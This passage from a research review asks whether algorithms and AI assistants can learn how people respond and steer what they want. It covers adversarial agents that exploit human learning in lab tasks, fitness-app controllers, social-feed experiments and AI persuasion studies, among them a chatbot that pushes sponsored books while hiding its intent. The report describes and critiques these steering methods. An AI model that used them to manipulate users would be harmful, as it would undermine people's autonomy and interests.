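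Another task, go/no-go, tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. Participants press the space bar when they see a common shape, which appears in 90% of 350 trials, and do nothing when they see a rare one. The adversary chose only the order of the shapes and received no information about the individual, so it worked in open loop. It moved the rare shapes toward the end, where people make more mistakes, but kept them spread out, since a cluster would make people more alert.

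The last task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round an investor receives 20 units and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The first began with high repayments, returning up to 75% to people who had invested very little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

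| Task | People used to fit the model | New people | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices on the target | 50%, if people split their choices evenly |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Trust game, selfish trustee | 232 | 209 | Trustee earned more | Random repayments |
| Trust game, fair trustee | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments |

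All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The comparison for the two squares is the weakest, because its 50% baseline is the rate expected from equal rewards, not one measured in a control group. In the go/no-go task, the researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, with or without the adversary. This could hide part of the effect, because the people the adversary disrupted most were the most likely to be excluded.

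The adversary did somewhat better against the fitted network than against people, drawing 76.4% of the network's choices to the target. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest the new participants may have differed from those who supplied the training data. An adversary also pushes people into situations that are rare in ordinary play, so the network has had little data on them.

An adversary is much less effective when it was trained against a different kind of learner from the one it faces. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option pays. It drew 73.4% of the Q-learner's choices to the target, but only 58.1% of the choices of the network fitted to people. The adversary trained against that network drew 55.2% of a Q-learner's choices.

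### What the adversary changes

George, Iyer and colleagues studied such attacks in *Attractor Inversion*, using networks with only four internal units, which are small enough to inspect. If the same event, such as choosing the first square and getting nothing, keeps happening to a network, its tendency to choose one option settles at a constant value, called a *fixed point*. In the task with two options, adversarial play moved the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option from 44% to 75% (−0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds). The fixed points for rewarded choices did not shift detectably.

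This fits the tactics that Dezfouli and colleagues saw in simulation. A person who has learned that the target is occasionally rewarded will keep choosing it through a run of failures, so the adversary can save rewards for later. But people who face an adversary also go through different sequences of events from people in ordinary play, and a small network fitted to different sequences may have different fixed points even if both groups learn in the same way.

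The go/no-go results are another reason for caution. The fixed point for the rare shape moved a long way, from −2.81 to +1.32, but Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary added only about two errors per person. A fixed point describes what would happen if an event repeated forever, which the rare shape never does.

George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed points under ordinary conditions predict how far an adversary will shift them, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. They hope to use this for safety monitoring, by identifying susceptible people in advance. However, if they measure the shift as the later value minus the earlier one, a slope near −1 would appear even if the two values were unrelated. A better test would be to predict which new people will choose the target most often.

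### The Choice Engineering Competition

The task with two squares comes from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The competition tested whether quantitative models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants worked under the same constraint of 100 choices, with 25 rewards on each side. In the static track they fixed the whole reward schedule in advance, while in the dynamic track they submitted a program that could react to each choice.

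There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, too many to test on people, but an entrant with a model can search for a good one in simulation. The organisers released data from more than 500 people to help entrants calibrate their models. According to *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*, these included 400 people split evenly across 20 random schedules.

Dan and Loewenstein used simulations to show how much it matters to have the right model of the person. Their simulated person was a Q-learner, and the alternative model was CATIE, which combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating the last choice.

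| How the designer chose the rewards | Q-learner's choices on the target |
|---|---|
| All target rewards first, all others last | 55% |
| Static schedule optimized for a Q-learner | 64% |
| Static schedule optimized for CATIE | 53% |
| Dynamic schedule optimized for a Q-learner | 70% |
| Dynamic schedule optimized for CATIE | 52% |

A designer with the wrong model did worse than one who simply put the target's rewards first.

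The competition tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person faced one entry, and the organisers assigned more people to the entries that were doing well. The overall winner used no fitted model of learning. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this algorithm, called RaCaS for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Its designers guessed that people would stay with an option whose rewards followed a pattern they could work out.

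For the first 11 trials, every second click on the target earns a reward. Rewards then come on every third click, then every fourth and every fifth, before becoming more frequent again toward the end. A click on the other side interrupts the pattern, which resumes only when the person returns to the target. RaCaS places the other side's rewards on trials when the target is also due to give one, so that people who are following the pattern miss them. It puts any of the other side's remaining rewards in the last few trials.

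The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. The effect size, d = 1.16, is the average shift away from 50% divided by the standard deviation between people, which was therefore about 17 percentage points. If the distribution was roughly bell-shaped, about one person in eight chose the target less than half the time.

These people collected an average of 25.4 rewards, about as many as they would have got by clicking at random. The ones who divided their choices most evenly collected 28. People who faced the other entries typically collected between 28 and 31, so RaCaS cost its participants only a few cents each. People might resist more if more money were at stake.

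Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake. The experiment supports this only weakly, because RaCaS also hid the other side's rewards. Participants therefore found that clicking on the target paid more often, so someone who cared only about money would also have come to prefer it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by hiding the other side's rewards just as well but paying out on the target at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether predictability, a feeling of control or something else attracted people.

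The organisers' paper, Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), reports that the best schedule came from the CATIE model and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition. This result apparently concerns the static track, since RaCaS did better than every entry in either track. CATIE's lead over the best intuitive schedule seems to have been small. One of the designers of RaCaS writes in *Behind RaCaS* that their hand-made static schedule drew about 64% of choices to the target, which was not significantly different from the result of the static track's winner.

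### Is a fitted model necessary?

Under the same rules and on the same online marketplace, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary drew 70% of choices to the target and RaCaS drew 69.8%. The samples were separate, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign that the fitted network gave the adversary a large advantage.

Both systems reacted to each person's choices, and this seems to have mattered more. RaCaS beat the best static schedule by about five percentage points. The toy feed that held a user's interest near 0.3 also relied on feedback from the user's choices.

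The designers of RaCaS did learn from people, though. They tried early schedules on themselves and their colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic, and they adjusted the algorithm after further laboratory trials. This was an informal kind of system identification, based on talking to participants instead of fitting equations. The resulting rule suits one task, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues used one procedure for three tasks and needed only data and an objective, with no theory about any of them. A company that wants to steer many kinds of choices, and already has the logs, would probably find their method much cheaper than inventing a new idea for each kind.

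A system can steer people in a simple task by using either someone's good idea about how people respond or a model fitted to their behaviour.

### Identifying one person at a time

The laboratory studies fitted one model to hundreds of people, but control engineers who work on health programmes have tried to fit a separate model to each participant. They use system identification, much as the researchers who studied pilots did. *Tutorial for Using Control Systems Engineering to Optimize Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions* (Hekler, Rivera and colleagues, 2018) explains the method using the example of Just Walk, a phone app for inactive, overweight adults who are middle-aged or older.

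Every morning for 12 weeks, the app suggested a step goal between the person's usual daily number and twice that number. It also offered 100 to 500 points for reaching the goal, with 500 points worth a dollar. The researchers fixed the sequences of goals and points in advance. Both looked random and varied enough to fit a model of the person's behaviour, a condition called persistent excitation. The two sequences did not rise and fall together, so the researchers could separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the money.

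The 16-day sequences each ran five times, so the researchers could fit a model to some of the cycles and check its predictions on the others. They avoided a 14-day cycle because each goal would then have fallen on the same day of the week every time. With 16 days, a goal that fell on a Monday in one cycle fell on a Wednesday in the next.

For each person, they then fitted an equation that, in its simplest form, is

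steps today = a × steps yesterday + b × goal + c × points + d × weekend + error

Engineers call this an ARX model, short for "autoregressive with exogenous input". The number a is the toy model's memory, and b and c are pushes. The researchers also tried adding other variables, such as how busy or stressed the person expected to be that day.

Across 20 people, the models' average fit (roughly, the share of variance they explained) was 19.2%, ranging from 6.3% to 46%. Sixteen of the 20 models exceeded 13%, the researchers' threshold for a useful model. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they include the data used for fitting and because the researchers tried many combinations of variables for each person. The researchers reduced this problem by favouring models that performed consistently from one cycle to the next.

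The fit also doesn't measure how far the app can steer someone. A model could reach 19% just by learning that a person walks less at weekends, which no app can change. Judging whether steering is feasible requires b and c and their uncertainty.

The best argument for individual models is that people differed in what predicted their walking. The most common model used only whether a day was a weekday or a weekend, and it was the best choice for just a quarter of the participants. Hekler and colleagues estimate that a single model for everybody would have used the wrong variables for the rest. However, with 80 days of noisy data per person, some of these differences may be due to chance.

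Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)*, extended the method to the timing of messages. They enrolled 48 people for 270 days and varied both the daily goals and up to four notifications a day, each of which encouraged a walk within the next three hours. The team wanted to know whether a notification works best when three conditions hold together:

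- **Need:** the person has been missing their step goals.
- **Opportunity:** the person has often walked at that time of day before.
- **Receptivity:** the person has had fewer than six messages in the past 72 hours and has tended to walk after receiving one.

The experiment sent notifications under different combinations of these conditions, including when some were not met. If an app always waited for the supposedly ideal moment, its data could not show whether other moments would have worked just as well.

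### From identification to control

YourMove goes further by letting a controller use each person's model. *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention* (Kim, Mansour-Assi and colleagues, 2025) describes this year-long trial with 386 inactive adults. Half have a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day and earn 150 points whenever they reach it. The others wear a smartwatch for ten days without goals, then go through 22-day cycles of varied goals and points. The researchers use these cycles to estimate a model for each person.

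After that, the controller simulates every night how the person would respond to different goals and points, both the next day and over the following weeks, and picks the combination that is likely to increase walking without making the person give up. If the person has missed the goal on five or more of the last seven days, the next goal can be at most 2,000 steps above their recent average. Once the person has walked at least 9,500 steps on six of the last seven days, the controller starts to withdraw the points. It can restore the points if the person then starts walking less.

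When its prediction turns out wrong, the controller relies more on what the person has responded to recently. This helps when the data go out of date. The model from the first few months provides a starting point, and feedback corrects for at least some of the changes since then.

Kim and colleagues planned to finish collecting data in August 2025 and expected results by early 2026. The design limits what those results can show about the controller. Participants in the personalized group also answer daily questions about themselves and use an online tool for planning and testing their own exercise strategies, which the comparison group doesn't get. If the personalized group did better, the planning tool could be the reason. The main outcome is also minutes of moderate to vigorous exercise, whereas the controller sets goals for steps, so the controller might have increased walking even if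 the main outcome didn't improve.

### PEARL: notifications for thousands of people

The largest of these experiments is PEARL, in which researchers at Google sent messages to Fitbit users and measured their steps. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, enrolled 13,463 people and analysed 7,711 who had walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day beforehand and whose trackers supplied enough data. One group received no messages. The other three got one message a day for 60 days from the same collection, but the method of selection differed:

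- **Random:** chance decided the theme and the time of day.
- **Fixed:** people answered a questionnaire about what kept them from exercising, and mostly received messages about those obstacles.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an algorithm picked one of six themes and either morning or afternoon, based on the person's characteristics and recent activity.

The algorithm was a *contextual bandit*, a method that learns which action gets the best immediate result in each situation. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the person's earlier habits. It chose the action with the best predicted result 70 or 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so it kept testing different actions throughout the trial.

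This table gives the differences in average daily steps, after allowing for each group's starting level of about 5,600.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages vs none | +78 (p = 0.33) | +63 (p = 0.45) |
| Fixed rule vs none | +58 (p = 0.47) | +75 (p = 0.36) |
| Reinforcement learning vs none | +296 (p = 0.0002) | +210 (p = 0.01) |
| Reinforcement learning vs random messages | +218 (p = 0.005) | +147 (p = 0.08) |
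| Reinforcement learning vs fixed rule | +238 (p = 0.002) | +135 (p = 0.10) |

The researchers had chosen four comparisons at month 2 as the trial's main test, including the last two in the table. None of the four was significant, and the last two in the table each had a p-value of 0.195 after correction for multiple comparisons. The month 2 comparison with no messages was not one of the four.

This does not show that the algorithm's advantage had disappeared, because the trial would usually miss a real advantage of 147 steps. It could reliably detect a difference from random messages only if that difference was at least 230 steps (2.8 standard errors, the standard used earlier for the toy feed). It is also unclear whether the effect was fading, because a separate model of the daily data estimated that the algorithm's advantage over no messages shrank by 0.6 steps per day, which was statistically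 indistinguishable from no change.

The group without messages also walked more after enrolling, by nearly 400 steps a day in the first month. Enrolment ran from February to June, so better weather may have helped. People selected for a low step count also include some who have just had an unusually inactive month and would soon have walked more anyway. Without this control group, the algorithm would have appeared to add nearly 700 steps instead of 296.

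The algorithm probably succeeded partly by learning what works for people in general. Compared with random selection, it sent 10% more messages about the ability to exercise, which users rated among the best, and 7% more messages later in the day. The fixed rule also personalized messages, but it often suggested using things like sidewalks or stairs that people did not have nearby. A useful further test would be to give everyone the messages that work best on average and measure how much personalization adds.

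### Choices, habits and preferences

In the laboratory studies, the task set the participants' goals. People choosing between two squares wanted smiling faces, and the systems changed people's beliefs about which square would produce them. The selfish trustee exploited people's beliefs about how much it would return, and the go/no-go adversary exploited lapses of attention. If people enjoy following patterns, RaCaS may have relied on that preference, but they would have had it before the experiment.

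Walking is closer to the behaviour that a feed or an assistant might change, because people decide for themselves, over months, how much to walk. But the people in these studies had volunteered for programmes to promote activity, and YourMove recruited only adults who were interested in exercising more, so the extra steps helped them do something they already wanted to do. These studies are therefore weak evidence of whether a system could make somebody care more about exercise, and even weaker evidence of whether it could turn somebody against it. PEARL's algorithm was also myopic, so its objective didn't reward changing what people would want later.

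PEARL repeated its questionnaire about ability, opportunity and motivation in the last week, but only 27% of participants completed it, and they were still receiving messages. Its step counts also come from the period when participants were receiving messages, so reminders, a new habit or a new preference could each explain the change in behaviour. Just Walk also appeared to increase steps, but it compared people only with their own earlier walking.

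To find out whether a habit has formed, an experimenter would have to stop the messages and keep measuring. YourMove does this in part by withdrawing points from people who are walking enough, although they keep the watch and the weekly text messages. If half of PEARL's 210 extra steps persisted after the messages stopped, reliably detecting the remaining 105 would take about 19,000 people in the two groups instead of 3,800. To tell a habit from a preference, the researchers would also have to ask people what they wanted.

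## Do today's recommender systems change what people want?

Feeds and video recommenders change what people see and do, and in some experiments they have slightly shifted political opinions. The strongest recent field experiments did not measure whether a feed lastingly changed what people want. Their questions were mostly about politics, where wants and beliefs are hard to separate. For example, someone who starts to rank crime among the country's most urgent problems may care about it more than before, or may now believe it is rising.

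### Switching an algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked one. These users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political posts. But the researchers reported in 2023 that they had detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that limited reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no such effect.

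These results could mean that feed algorithms have no political influence, or that the algorithm had changed people before the experiment and the change outlasted it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility by switching an algorithm on as well as off. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active US users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

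The table compares people who switched with people who kept their old feed. Effects are in standard deviations. *Affective polarization* is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

| | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current events | +0.12 (p = 0.004) | +0.02 (p = 0.45) |
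| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who switched the algorithm on, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. A small sample can't explain this, because the comparison for switching off included three times as many people as the one for switching on.

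Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. People keep following such accounts when they return to a chronological feed, so they keep seeing the posts. In control terms, the list of followed accounts is part of the system's memory, but it is stored in the user's account, not in the person. To find out whether the person had changed too, an experimenter would have to switch the algorithm off and restore the old list.

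The two groups may also have differed from the start, since people on the chronological feed had chosen it. Adjusting for age, education and other measured traits made little difference, but a trait such as a desire for control could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

### Reranking hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues varied people's exposure to one kind of post on X, whereas switching a whole algorithm changes many things at once. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. A browser extension then moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten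 days, with altered feeds for the last seven.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler (0.2 to 4.8). Both estimates are imprecise. Anger, measured by questions in the feed, fell by about 5 points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more. The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, so these reactions probably faded quickly.

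Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) tested five alternative rankers with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Some rankers favoured constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from credible sources. On average, the rankers reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

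This was one of ten primary outcomes and was significant at the 5% level, which alone would be modest evidence. The evidence is stronger because the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more on X, so a less polarizing feed doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

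### Slanted videos for 23 minutes

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from menus of four recommendations. A balanced recommender offered two videos on each side of the issue. A slanted one offered three on the same side as the video they had just watched and one on the other side.

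The slanted menus changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. In one study, conservatives with slanted menus moved 0.03 toward the conservative end of a 0-to-1 scale, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. Nearly all the other attitude effects were indistinguishable from zero, although the studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04.

This is good evidence that a single session doesn't radicalize most viewers. But the two recommenders differed little in practice. Slanted menus raised the share of videos from a person's own side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives, and 12 points is about half a video over four choices.

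The fourth experiment showed people a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect. Whether the videos were liberal or conservative had a modest effect on moderates, so the method could detect persuasion.

### What people say they want

Two audits of X asked people about their wants more directly. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed 806 users tweets from their ranked and chronological feeds in February 2023 and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations). But they rated political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, and the people who wrote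 the ranked political tweets sounded much angrier.

Ranking a feed by users' answers would not necessarily make it more even-handed. When Milli and colleagues reranked the tweets this way, hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 users' stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. On average, users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (+0.30) but negatively with those the algorithm amplified (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

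One possible cause is that people reply to posts they object to. The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so an angry reply could lead to the user being shown more posts like the one that provoked it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether this happens, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

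Both audits are snapshots, so they show a gap between what people do and what they want but can't show whether either has changed. If X's feed had strongly pulled people's values toward the ones it amplifies, the correlation of −0.15 should be positive by now. The negative correlation is only weak evidence against such a pull, because the algorithm may have changed too recently for people's values to have shifted in response.

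### How far ahead do platforms look?

According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranker in 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether the user would repost it, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. TikTok's ranker reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. A ranker can predict these responses to a single item without modelling how the item will change the user's interests.

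Companies look further ahead when they choose between rankers. They give different versions to different users and favour the versions that keep people coming back. As in the earlier woodworking example, this can select for versions that influence users, even if every version is myopic.

Reinforcement learning, which YouTube has explored, would build the longer horizon into the ranker. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov et al., 2019) addresses one difficulty with this approach: the user's hidden, or "latent", state changes slowly, which makes learning harder. Stray and colleagues cite the paper for the industry's experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. Somebody who watches 50 clips a day sees 4,500 in that time, so each clip accounts for about 0.02% of the eventual change on average.

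A system that overcame this obstacle would be modelling how its recommendations affect the user later, as steering requires. But the hidden state it tracks could be the user's satisfaction with the app, which it could raise without changing anything else the user wants.

### Why the findings differ

An experiment can miss a real effect by ending too soon. If a feed's influence is constant and the response has a time constant τ, the share of the final effect visible after a time T is 1 − e^(−T/τ). This table applies the formula to three of the experiments. For the six-month experiment, T is four months because the last survey came in January, about four months after the feeds were first altered.

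| Experiment | Exposure | τ = 1 week | τ = 3 months | τ = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | 63% | 7% | 1% |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | 100% | 42% | 6% |
| Stray and colleagues | 4 months | 100% | 74% | 15% |

The 23-minute video sessions would reveal less than 1% in every column, unless opinions respond within minutes, as they do in some persuasion experiments.

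If feelings toward the other party had a time constant of three months, four months of reranking should have had about ten times the effect of one week. The measured effects were 1.5 degrees after four months and 2.1 degrees after one week. This comparison is rough, because the two studies measured slightly different things and the longer one didn't rerank feeds on people's phones. Still, the results show no sign of a large effect that builds up slowly. Stray and colleagues suspect that their results show the full effect, but the three-month figure describes how people adjust to an algorithm, and political attitudes may take longer to change.

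Some outcomes may also be harder to change than others. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X experiment works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identity, which may take much longer than several weeks to change. This can't be the whole explanation, because reranking hostile posts changed affective polarization within a week, while X's own algorithm did not change it in seven weeks. An intervention aimed at hostile posts may also affect hostility more than a general switch between feeds, which has many effects that can partly cancel out.

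A small average effect can also hide strong effects on some people. If a feed shifts 10% of its users by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the rest, the average shift is 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting that would take about 12,500 people split into two equal groups, or fewer if researchers could use participants' earlier answers to reduce the noise. In the experiment on X's algorithm, Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift in opinions, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

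Finally, an algorithm can influence people by changing what others post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. An experiment that gives a few thousand people a different feed can't detect this effect, because their posts come from the same supply as the control group's.

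### An experiment that would test steering

None of these experiments was designed to steer anyone toward a chosen state. Most compared two or a few feeds, and everyone in a group got the same ranking rule. X's algorithm optimizes for engagement, so any effect on opinions is a by-product. Steering could therefore be feasible even after a null result, and finding an effect wouldn't show that a system could learn how an individual responds and exploit it.

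Nor does a single measurement reveal the response dynamics. The shift of 0.12 after seven weeks could come from a response with a time constant of two weeks, in which case it was already close to its limit. If the time constant were a year, the same shift would be on its way to about 0.95. (Cheng and colleagues' steerability of consumption has a similar limitation, since it covers only the next step.)

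A direct test could recruit volunteers who agree to let a video app try to change how much they like either woodworking or gardening, without knowing which. For two months, the app would show each person clips in random blocks and fit a model to that person. It would then pick one of the two hobbies at random and spend two more months trying to change how much the person likes it. For a third of the volunteers, a controller would choose clips using the person's own model. For another third, it would use a model of the average user, and the rest would get a fixed schedule of clips about the target hobby. Afterwards, everyone would see mixed menus of clips for several months.

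If people with different targets end up with different interests, the app can steer what people want. Comparing the first two groups would show whether learning about the individual helps it do so, and the mixed menus would show how fast the change fades. The researchers would also have to separate behaviour, belief and preference. They could measure behaviour by recording what people watch, and belief by testing what they know about the cost and difficulty of each hobby. To measure preference, they could then give everyone the same facts and a choice between two free classes.

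Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 800 people, and a difference of 0.1 takes about 3,100. Stray and colleagues recruited more than that. Hobbies are a fairly harmless target, but the results might not carry over to politics, where many people hold their views more firmly. An experiment that aimed an optimizer at people's votes would be hard to justify.

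## Do conversational assistants learn and steer users faster than recommenders?

An AI assistant seems better equipped than a feed to learn about a user and steer them. It can write new messages instead of choosing from a catalogue, it receives sentences instead of clicks, and it can ask questions. Many assistants also have a memory of past conversations, and all start with broad knowledge of people from their training data. A feed's main advantage is its number of interactions, since someone may watch 50 clips in an evening but consult an assistant twice a day.

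Researchers have measured some of these differences by comparing chat logs with search and viewing histories, assistants with and without memory, and conversations with fixed messages. Nobody appears to have isolated the value of asking questions or of broad prior knowledge, though some results are relevant to both.

### What a conversation reveals

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated personal facts such as their age or religion, then had the language model Llama 3.3 70B infer each person's traits from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect answers. When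 it got a person's gender or country right, it typically needed only the first 5% of the history, which is a few dozen messages for an average user. When it got age group right, it typically needed the first 70%.

For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers could repeat the test on other records of the same people:

| Trait (F1) | YouTube viewing | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches |
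|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting preference | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Age group | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Education | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Income | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Religion | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The viewing history is closest to what a feed records, and conversations revealed more than it did about five of the six traits. The gap was largest for voting preference, the only opinion in the table. But a platform also records how long people watched each video, so the test probably understates what a feed can learn. The gender scores are less impressive than they look, because 174 of the 212 people were men and always guessing "man" would score about 0.74.

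The model's prior knowledge of people also caused errors. In the full sample, it misclassified half of the women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. Its prior came from the wrong population, a problem that also affects models such as Centaur.

Other studies suggest that accuracy depends on what people say. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine personal attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of them, but the conversations were synthetic. Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an average correlation of 0.37 between traits predicted from job interviews and measured ones. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*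 (2025) found that models struggle with traits people rarely voice, such as a tendency to find fault with others. Questions can draw out what people don't volunteer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* also describes simulated versions of 1,052 people, built from two-hour interviews, that reproduced their answers with a reported accuracy of 85%.

All of these studies measure how well a system can infer what a person is like. Steering also requires knowing how the person will respond to a message, and the best evidence on that comes from persuasion experiments.

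### Persuasion in a single conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes. In the average condition, it moved their ratings 9.4 points relative to a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than 200-word messages by the same models.

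Much of this persuasive power seems to come from how much information a model can supply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. The models beat champion debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had researched the issues. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap only slightly. But when the researchers held a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it tied with the coached debaters. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

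These two projects mostly concern beliefs and opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI models raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 conditions, though noise could hide a moderate correlation among so few. But in the second experiment, the prompt to supply information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models may mainly have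 led them to act on what they already wanted.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing an assistant with a ranker. In its shopping experiment, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored".

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
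|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, so the chatbot's arguments mattered more than the change from search to chat. People in every group were about equally willing to give up their book for a dollar. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, compared with 1 point in the search group. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a single choice. But a reader who accepts a favourable description of a book has changed a belief about that book, and may have the same taste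 in books as before.

### Does knowing the individual matter?

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the arguments. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, and used those details to select each reply. This table compares the average benefit with that of other changes:

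| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization, averaged over all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model of persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

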